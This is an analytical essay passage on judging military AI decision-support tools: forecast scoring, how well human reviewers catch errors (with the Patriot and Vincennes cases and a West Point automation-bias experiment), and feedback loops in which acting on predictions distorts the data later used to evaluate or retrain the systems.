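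Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely to be true were true 58 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score on those statements was 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.81, or about 0.35, where lower is better. Answering "fifty-fifty" every time would have scored 0.25. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. These were quick survey answers rather than finished staff work, but they suggest that an officer's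 feeling of certainty is a poor standard for judging a machine's forecast.

Analysts' forecasts about intentions can be scored too. One real Canadian forecast, given in an article in Policy Options, put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at one in ten. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 such forecasts and found very good calibration. The analysts were also good at giving higher probabilities to events that happened. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing this result too directly with the poorer ones in earlier research. Even so, the result shows that it is possible to build a record of forecasting mysteries. Such a record also partly answers Pfaff's worry about new situations, because a record drawn from many different crises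 measures how well a forecaster copes with unfamiliar ones.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how good they are. Friedman adds that practitioners rarely state explicit probabilities and that the most important judgements are often classified. Decision-support software could remove the first obstacle by storing a probability, a deadline and a definition of success with every forecast.

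Scoring works best for forecasts of fairly common events in the near future. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Their programme's Brier scores, where lower is better, were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. But the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and events that experts considered between 10 and 90 per cent likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be for the gains to disappear. If software correctly gives a 1 per cent chance of invasion each month, an invasion will occur on average about once every eight years, and the army will have replaced the software many times by then.

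Even skilled forecasters make many mistakes on ordinary questions. In a rough model by Tetlock and colleagues, the best forecasters could predict 84 per cent of the events that happen only by also raising false alarms about half of those that do not happen. That may be accurate enough for putting troops on alert, but it is far too inaccurate for a strike.

Plans are harder to score than forecasts. Staff can break a plan into predictions, such as "the bridge will be open by Thursday" or "the enemy will send reinforcements from the north within two days", and score each one. The scores show whether the planner understands the situation, but not whether another plan would have worked better. A simulation can compare plans, but only if it is sound. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from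 those based on physics, have been adequately validated.

Scored forecasts could also test Pfaff's proposal. If teams with high fit scores later make better forecasts than teams with low ones, commanders will have a reason to take fit seriously. Otherwise, the scores measure something else, perhaps how comfortable people feel with the software.

### Limits on scope

Probasco and colleagues think commanders now risk expecting an oracle's foresight from software. Their title comes from the story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. It told him that he would destroy a great empire, and he did, but the empire was his own. Thousands of coin tosses can show that heads comes up half the time, but they don't reveal the next toss. Predicting war is more like predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, because the opponent is also trying to be unpredictable.

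Probasco and colleagues also point to a shortage of examples. Meteorologists have enormous amounts of weather data, but at most hundreds of uprisings have been recorded. Where there are too few observations, the researchers consider AI less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case.

Their remedy is to define what each system may do and test it on those tasks. They are especially wary of language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends orders to drones. An operator who gets good answers to one kind of question will be tempted to ask another kind that the system hasn't been tested on. They also want commanders to be able to withdraw a system when conditions change.

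The wording of a forecast can also limit its scope. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases in which certain indicators were present. The second version makes clear that the number describes the past, which should prompt the operator to ask whether the current case is similar. It would be better still if it included the number of cases. It can still mislead if someone picked the indicators after seeing which cases ended in unrest.

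Pfaff agrees that uncertainty will remain and that people should assess the human-machine team as a whole. But he sees generating explanations under uncertainty as one of the most valuable uses of AI, while Probasco and colleagues want extra scrutiny for any system that predicts human behaviour. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further and argues that AI cannot reliably even complement people in understanding the strategic environment. He relies on Carl von Clausewitz's observation that war is directed at an opponent who reacts. That is a good argument against certainty, but it applies to human forecasters too, so it does not show that a commander would do better without the software. Scored forecasts could help to establish whether a commander would.

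The two approaches are compatible if operators treat suggestions and forecasts differently. Software with no record of success can still suggest explanations for the vehicles in the valley, if people treat those explanations as ideas to investigate. It should have a record on the same kind of question before its probabilities influence a decision. A unit might use the software's forecasts of enemy movements over the next two days, which the unit can score every week, but not its estimate of whether the enemy government will fall.

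## The operator's judgement as a check on the system

Having a person review every output before anyone acts on it is a reason to trust the whole arrangement only if the reviewer catches the software's mistakes. An armed force can offer this review as an assurance even if the software has no track record and its explanations prove little. Admiral Cooper gave this kind of assurance about the campaign against Iran. Reviewers can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following an output when the other available evidence should have led the person to reject it, and algorithm aversion means rejecting an output that the evidence favours.

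### How much a reviewer adds

Suppose software reports 1,000 launchers and 100 of the labels are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 mistakes leaves 20, so errors fall from 10 per cent of the reports to 2 per cent. A reviewer who catches only 10 leaves 90, or 9 per cent. If e is the software's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, then

share of outputs that are wrong and get through = e × (1 − c)

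An official description of the procedure could be identical for both reviewers: a trained analyst confirms every label.

A reviewer can also achieve a high catch rate by rejecting most labels. One who rejected four labels in five at random would catch 80 of the 100 mistakes, but would also discard 720 of the 900 correct labels. Of the 200 labels left, 20 would be wrong, the same 10 per cent as before review. A careful reviewer who catches the same 80 mistakes and wrongly rejects only 45 correct labels approves 875, of which about 2.3 per cent are wrong. Review makes the approved labels more accurate only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones.

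The catch rate also has to be measured on the kinds of mistakes this software makes. Suppose an analyst notices 90 per cent of the software's errors when it has mistaken a shadow for a launcher, but only 10 per cent when it has mistaken a good decoy for a real target. If 30 of 100 errors involve shadows and 70 involve decoys, she catches 27 shadows and 7 decoys, or 34 per cent of the errors. A test that used only shadows would have put her catch rate at 90 per cent. Adding a colleague who is fooled by the same decoys would help little, and it might make both of them less careful. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported in a 2010 review that people tend to put in less effort when they share a monitoring task.

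### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically or after its crew confirms. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first loss. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When they got no reply, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

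The crew did make a check, but it could hardly have exposed the mistake because it repeated one of the computer's own tests. The computer already counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its pilot and navigator didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters or view of the other air traffic. The inquiry board thought that a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

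The board also criticised the software and the training. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

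*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require contrary evidence. According to the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none, so the case fits neither form well. The paper nevertheless treats the Patriot shootings as examples of the bias, because investigators found that operators had noticed incorrect displays. The British summary contains nothing about faulty displays.

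The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly forces at 18 per cent, but with two incidents, that implies only about 11 engagements. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. But a greater role would have done little for the Tornado unless the Patriot crew had also had more information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the target, as Patriot's operating mode required.

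### The Vincennes in 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same work as Patriot, but the Navy has favoured the judgement of its crews. Several sailors take part in identifying each track, even when the system could do it alone. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, and killed nearly 300 people.

Writers on automation often treat the Iran Air case as the opposite of the Patriot case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official record contradicts the claim that Aegis identified the airliner. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that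 Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The sensor data were accurate, but people had to work out what the data meant.

The Vincennes crew made at least two mistakes. One sailor picked up a military IFF signal and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield until someone changed the setting by hand. Then, when the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, another sailor began to report that it was descending. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew also misread the airliner's speed.

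The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than five minutes to decide about the aircraft, which did not answer his warnings. He gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of a descent. The chairman doubted that this report alone determined the captain's decision. He was defending a captain of his own armed forces, but his list of the other pressures is convincing.

The crew did override correct data, in the sense that they acted on something else. But there is no evidence that anyone read "climbing" on a display and decided that the machine was wrong. People passed on wrong words in place of right numbers, and three others on watch agreed, perhaps without looking for themselves. The chairman recommended examining whether the large display could state if an aircraft was ascending or descending. The case is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, but it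 does show that the people between a system and a decision can add errors of their own. If they turn a share a of the correct outputs into wrong decisions, the total becomes

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × a

If the software is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its reviewers correct half of those errors but wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct outputs, the error rate rises from 2 per cent to almost 3 per cent.

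Neither disaster shows whether the Army's policy or the Navy's is safer. Comparing the policies would require counting the threats each service correctly shot down and the airliners it correctly left alone.

### The West Point experiment

In an experiment, researchers can count successes as well as failures. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

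Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In each one they gave an answer and then, in most cases, received a recommendation. They read on screen that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

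The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
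| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The adjusted figures come from 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, so they are about twice as high. They allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

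Kahn and colleagues label the fourth row algorithm aversion, but the counts suggest that it does not show both groups rejecting good advice nearly half the time. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which would come to about 519 easier rounds with advice. The published total is 516, so it must include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If half the advice was right, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 rounds with correct advice, and in many of these they had probably been right from the start. A proper measure of aversion would leave those rounds out. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, so it remains unknown whether the cadets were as averse to good advice as the public.

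The result on wrong advice is more reliable, but it still calls for caution. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people learned a good deal about AI in between. Just under half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little basis for rejecting advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

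The advice was also right only about half the time, which made it worthless on a question with two answers. Anyone who could do the task did best by ignoring it. The cadets' reluctance to switch helped them here, but the same habit would make them less accurate with software that is right 95 per cent of the time. One result suggests they were not just being stubborn. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent when its testing was described as unfinished. The public hardly distinguished between the two, switching in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds.

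The West Point experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. Its results therefore do not show how often cadets would make errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. An analyst who sees no blue outline on Maven's map, for example, may assume that there is no school to avoid.

### What knowledge, rank and time pressure change

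Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice, but concede that they cannot prove it. Their evidence about exposure to AI is mixed. Within the experiment, neither a person's background in AI nor their trust in it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice.

In an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, from whom the 702 members of the public were drawn. They estimated that people with the least background in AI would switch their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most background. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. But they counted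 every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall among the most knowledgeable could partly reflect people refusing good advice. That group was also small, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The results are therefore weak evidence that a short course on AI would make operators worse.

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people either. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of those pilots, 75 per cent shut it down, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist. A later study found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In a 2023 study, wrong computer advice on mammograms made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

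Studies suggest that military personnel are fairly cautious about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The West Point cadets had similar views. A larger share of them than of the public found AI exciting, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it was more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points. Trust did not predict who followed wrong advice, so a command should not use such opinions to judge how well its officers would review a target.

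Time pressure probably matters more, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. They had less time and saw less of the aircraft in those rounds, so either could be the reason. It may be sensible to take advice more readily when the aircraft is harder to see.

Jovchevski and colleagues classify an error as wrongful use or misuse of the system, rather than automation bias, when the operator has no time to verify the output. They apply this to Lavender, citing reports that officers spent only seconds on each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, the main fault lies above the operator, and training operators to be more sceptical would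 not correct it.

### Whether better software can be more dangerous

Some philosophers and engineers argue that improving a system can make it more dangerous, because people stop checking it. They build on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures. She wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective watch on a display where very little happens. As the software improves, operators see fewer errors, come to assume that it is always right, and lose the skills they would need to take over. On this argument, a system that is nearly always right is worse than a mediocre one that keeps people alert, unless it is so reliable that their inattention no longer matters.

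Experiments support the central step. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency was worse when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, which suggests that Bainbridge's point about a quiet display is also relevant to a busy wartime targeting cell.

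The loss of attention outweighs the improvement in the software if more errors get through than before. When the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of its errors, uncaught errors make up 2 per cent of its outputs. The table shows how many errors the reviewer must still catch for better software to do no worse than this.

| Software's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
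|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 8% | 75% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% | 33% |
| 2% | None |

If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent but the reviewer grows bored and catches only 40 per cent of the errors, then errors get through in 3 per cent of outputs and the upgrade has done harm. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the new arrangement is safer even if the reviewer catches nothing. The argument that a more accurate system can be less safe therefore holds for a middle range of error rates, whose lower end is the rate at which errors got past the reviewer before the upgrade. It also depends on treating all errors as equally bad, but those that remain in very good software may be the strange ones that nobody prepared for.

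The West Point experiment can't show how much attention falls in practice, because participants typically finished the survey in 12 minutes and wrong advice was too common for anyone to grow complacent.

A command could keep reviewers alert by planting known errors among the real outputs, which would be better than keeping worse software for that purpose. It would have to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before those errors reached a weapon. Planting errors also measures the catch rate, c. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors in a month, c is about 40 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble the software's own, or the result will mean little. Holding reviewers accountable may also help. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their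 decisions.

Another remedy is to let the software make only decisions where a mistake does little damage. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, designed a system in 2018 that could accept simple claims but not decline any, and staff handled the rest. A similar rule for targeting would let software halt a strike by itself, for instance if it found a school inside the blast area, but never start one. A false alarm could still let a real launcher escape, so the rule suits planned strikes better than self-defence.

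### When review is a ground for trust

A reviewer needs enough time to check a recommendation properly. If each check takes ten minutes, twenty analysts can check 120 recommendations an hour, while Maven can reportedly generate 1,000. If they check 120 at random, catch 80 per cent of the errors among those and approve the other 880 unchecked, they catch 9.6 per cent of all the errors, about the same as the careless reviewer who caught 10 per cent. They could instead pass on only the 120 they have checked, but the number of strikes would then depend on how fast people can check, and a commander who wants speed may not accept that.

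Some procedures specify in advance what operators should do when time runs out. According to a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, a crew's IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew should still assume that the contact was an enemy. Such a rule may be necessary for a ship under attack, but it makes no sense when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

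The reviewer also needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a second sensor, the original intelligence report or a colleague who knows the district. The Tornado's crew lacked this. Someone has to consult such evidence while the decision is still open, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship showed. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend tools that prompt operators to reflect before they accept an output. These should help operators who would otherwise not check the evidence. They may do less for an operator who sees contrary evidence and still assumes that the machine is right. That operator needs to see examples of the machine being wrong.

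Skill means being able to do the task without the software. An analyst who cannot tell a launcher from a lorry unaided cannot check the software's label. These skills fade, so analysts need regular practice on unlabelled images. They should also study the typical mistakes of the software they use. The Patriot crews were fully trained, but their training was mostly on threats in general.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse, which depends partly on the system's settings. In Patriot's automatic engagement mode, the system fires unless someone stops it, so a crew member who is unsure and does nothing has in effect agreed. In semi-automatic mode, doing nothing prevents the shot. The ability to refuse also depends on rank and incentives. An analyst who must justify every refusal in writing but no approval will tend to approve, and that approval may later serve as a training label for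 the next model.

A command cannot judge any of this from the number of refusals alone. Suppose its operators refuse 1 per cent of recommendations, and every refusal is correct. If tests with planted errors show that they catch 80 per cent of mistakes, the software is wrong about 1.25 per cent of the time. If they catch only 10 per cent, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

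## How acting on recommendations distorts the data

Test records, calibrated scores and reviewers' catch rates all depend on data about earlier outputs. Once people act on a system's outputs, their actions help produce those data, and the record may no longer show how often the system is right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A new season or a different camera can also change the data, but using the system does not cause those changes.

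Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish several feedback loops in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. In military use, acting on a recommendation can change the outcome or determine which outcomes anyone observes. A command may store an operator's approval as proof that the output was right. The enemy and the local population may change their behaviour in response. Someone can also file a language model's output as a report, which the software later retrieves as if it were a new source.

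Acting on an identification affects the data differently from acting on a forecast. Firing at a vehicle cannot change whether it was a launcher, though it can destroy the evidence. A convoy commander who hears a forecast of an ambush can make the forecast false by taking another road.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting with statistics and economic theory was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and change the result. The sociologist Robert Merton later popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that people make true by acting on it. A self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that reports a clear route, which drivers then fill.

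Acting on a forecast can make it come true or make it look wrong. If software forecasts that a village will turn hostile and soldiers raid it, angry residents may attack the next patrol. If it forecasts an ambush and the convoy takes another route, the log will show a false alarm, even if the enemy was waiting. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the same problem in schools. Software correctly identifies pupils who are unlikely to graduate, the school helps them, they graduate, and the original predictions look wrong.

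Scoring many forecasts does not solve this. Imagine a road on which unwarned convoys have an 80 per cent chance of being ambushed. Warnings make troops more careful, so the chance falls steadily as the forecast rises, down to 20 per cent when the software is certain of an ambush. If f is the forecast, then

chance of an ambush = 0.8 − 0.6 × f

Suppose the chance of an ambush on a road is 80 per cent without a warning, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 points. A forecast of 80 per cent is then followed by ambushes only 32 per cent of the time, so it looks badly wrong. A forecast of 50 per cent lowers the chance by 30 points, to 50 per cent, and so comes true exactly. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one forecast will always come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the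 forecast. This answered Morgenstern's claim that such forecasts were impossible. But an officer who sees forecasts of 50 per cent followed by ambushes half the time may conclude that the road's risk is 50 per cent, when it is 80 per cent for anyone who has not heard the warning.

### Finding caches where the patrols go

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that people learn only for the cases they chose to act on. For example, an employer finds out how well an applicant works only after hiring them, and an army finds out whether a building contains hidden weapons only after searching it.

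Suppose that districts A and B have equal numbers of arms caches, and that any patrol in either district finds one with probability 0.1. Enough caches remain throughout for this probability to stay the same. On the first day a headquarters sends ten patrols to each district, and they find two caches in A and one in B. The difference is due to chance, and the counts would differ on about 69 per cent of days with ten patrols in each district. The software ranks districts by the number of caches found, so it recommends sending all 20 patrols to A. The headquarters does so from then on, and the patrols find about two caches a day. By the end of day 11 the expected record is 22 caches in A and one in B.

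The software now correctly forecasts about two finds a day in A, but nobody has measured B since the first day. An officer who compares forecasts with results will find nothing wrong, and a developer who retrains the software on this record will make it more likely to recommend A.

Dividing finds by patrols reveals part of the mistake. A has 22 finds from 210 patrols and B has one from ten, which is about 10 per cent in each. At that rate, however, there was a 35 per cent chance that the first ten patrols in B would find nothing. The software would then have estimated B's rate at zero and sent no more patrols there, so it would never have received the data that could correct the estimate.

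Rules more cautious than sending every patrol to the leading district can also fail. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a single police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The software picks the area at random, with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there. The paper represents this record as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Drawing a red ball sends the officer to the red area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another red ball goes into the urn, which makes future visits to the red area more likely.

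When the two areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of the officer's visits is random rather than settling at half, and the distribution of that share depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with two balls for A and one for B, as in the record after the first day of patrols, A has a 75 per cent chance of ending up with more than half the visits and a 19 per cent chance of ending up with more than 90 per cent. Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If the officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second area's share of visits approaches 100 per cent.

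Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on police records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on the estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but in the urn simulation it eventually received all of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the distortion but did not remove it. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates.

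These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they do not show how far any real police force was misled. But the model's assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go favors the software. An army in hostile territory may be worse off than the police, since it probably receives fewer voluntary reports and depends more on its own discoveries.

### Approvals and silence as proof

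A database can easily store a reviewer's opinion of an output as a fact. If software reports 1,000 launchers, 100 of them wrongly, a hurried reviewer might catch ten of the errors and approve the other 990 reports. A command that treats approval as confirmation will then record the software's precision as 99 per cent, when the true figure is 90.

Retraining on those approvals can make the problem worse. Of the 990 "confirmed" launchers, 90 are misidentified objects that the reviewer failed to catch. If most of these are good decoys, the next model will learn to label such decoys as launchers. It may also do so with more confidence, which gives the reviewer even less reason to object.

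Judging the system by the results of strikes instead of by approvals avoids this problem only if someone discovers the errors. Suppose that 30 of 100 strikes hit the wrong target. The drone feed shows destroyed buildings in every case, and only six of the errors are discovered, perhaps because relatives complain or journalists visit. If the command counts every other strike as a success, it records a precision of 94 per cent when the true figure is 70 per cent.

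That difference could change the decision to strike. An operator who needs a 90 per cent chance of being right would conclude from the record that the system meets this standard, although it falls far short. The record would also make poor training data, because 24 of the 94 apparent successes, or about one in four, were errors.

In general, if e is the true error rate and d is the share of errors that someone discovers, then

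recorded precision = 1 − e × d

If investigators find only a fifth of errors, a rise in the error rate from 30 to 40 per cent lowers recorded precision by two points, from 94 to 92 per cent. If investigators also become busier and find only a tenth of errors, recorded precision instead rises to 96 per cent. A faster campaign could plausibly cause both changes, since it leaves less time to choose targets and to investigate complaints.

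### Enemies and civilians adapt

People who know or guess what a system looks for can change how they appear to it. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. In their simulation of credit scoring, loan applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines to seem less likely to default. Each applicant weighed a better score against the effort of the change, so the details that counted most in the score changed most.

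An enemy has a strong motive to mislead the software. If the software treats a radio mast as a sign of a headquarters, the enemy can move the masts from its headquarters to empty buildings. The attackers may eventually notice the false alarms at the empty buildings, but they will probably never record the headquarters that the software missed, because it raised no alarm there.

A system's precision can stay high while it becomes much less useful. Suppose a system finds 90 of 100 launchers and raises ten false alarms, for a precision of 90 per cent. Half of the launcher crews then learn to hide from it completely. It finds 45 of the other 50 and raises five false alarms. Its precision is still 90 per cent, but it now misses 55 launchers instead of ten.

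Civilians also adapt, and this can make them look more suspicious. If people believe that aircraft track their phones, many will switch them off or leave them at home. Software that treats a silent phone as a sign of a fighter will then flag more people whose phones are silent only because they fear being tracked.

### Reports that return as sources

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when a claim comes back to them through another channel and looks like independent confirmation. Language models make this easier because they can both write reports and search for them.

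Suppose the probability that a house is a command post is 10 per cent, and an informant's report multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 31 per cent. A language model summarises the report and an analyst files the summary. A week later a colleague asks about the house, and the model retrieves both the informant's report and the earlier summary. If the colleague counts them as two independent reports, the probability rises to 64 per cent. If the same thing happens once more, it rises to 88 per cent without any new observation of the house.

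The loop can start without any retraining, as soon as the summary is searchable, possibly within minutes. The wording may also become more certain along the way, for instance if a summary shortens "possible command post" to "command post."

A slower loop begins if developers train new models on an archive that contains the output of old ones. Researchers have worried that repeated training on generated text will make models' output less varied and eventually cause the models to collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) cites evidence that fresh or accumulated real data can keep such training stable. An intelligence agency could use this remedy only if it knew which of its reports contained new observations. A machine-written report in a standard format, like the one about the Chinese ship, may be hard to tell from one written by a person.

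### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by repeatedly retraining the model on recent examples and deploying each new version. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this process converges on one model.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results when people use a model with settings θ, the numbers it acquires in training. In the search for caches, a model that favours A leads to different records from a model that favours B.

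Let Z be a single case together with its outcome, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on that case. The squared error used in the Brier score is one example. The performative risk is the average penalty on the data that the model's own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases on which people judge them. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models.

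A performatively stable model, θ_PS, meets a different condition:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The model is the best fit to the data that its own use has produced, so developers who retrain on those data get the same model back. But the comparison with other models is incomplete, because it relies only on data from the current model's use, and each of the other models would have produced different data if people had used it instead.

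Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model's settings change slightly. The shift is measured in earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of soil. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and so how precisely the data determine the best model. Retraining therefore converges when the model influences the data weakly enough that each new fit outweighs the disturbance it causes.

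After each round, the gap between the current model and the stable one is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original gap. The ambush forecasts behave similarly. If developers start at 80 per cent and reset the forecast each time to the rate they have just observed, it moves to 32, 61, 44 and then 54 per cent, and gradually settles at 50.

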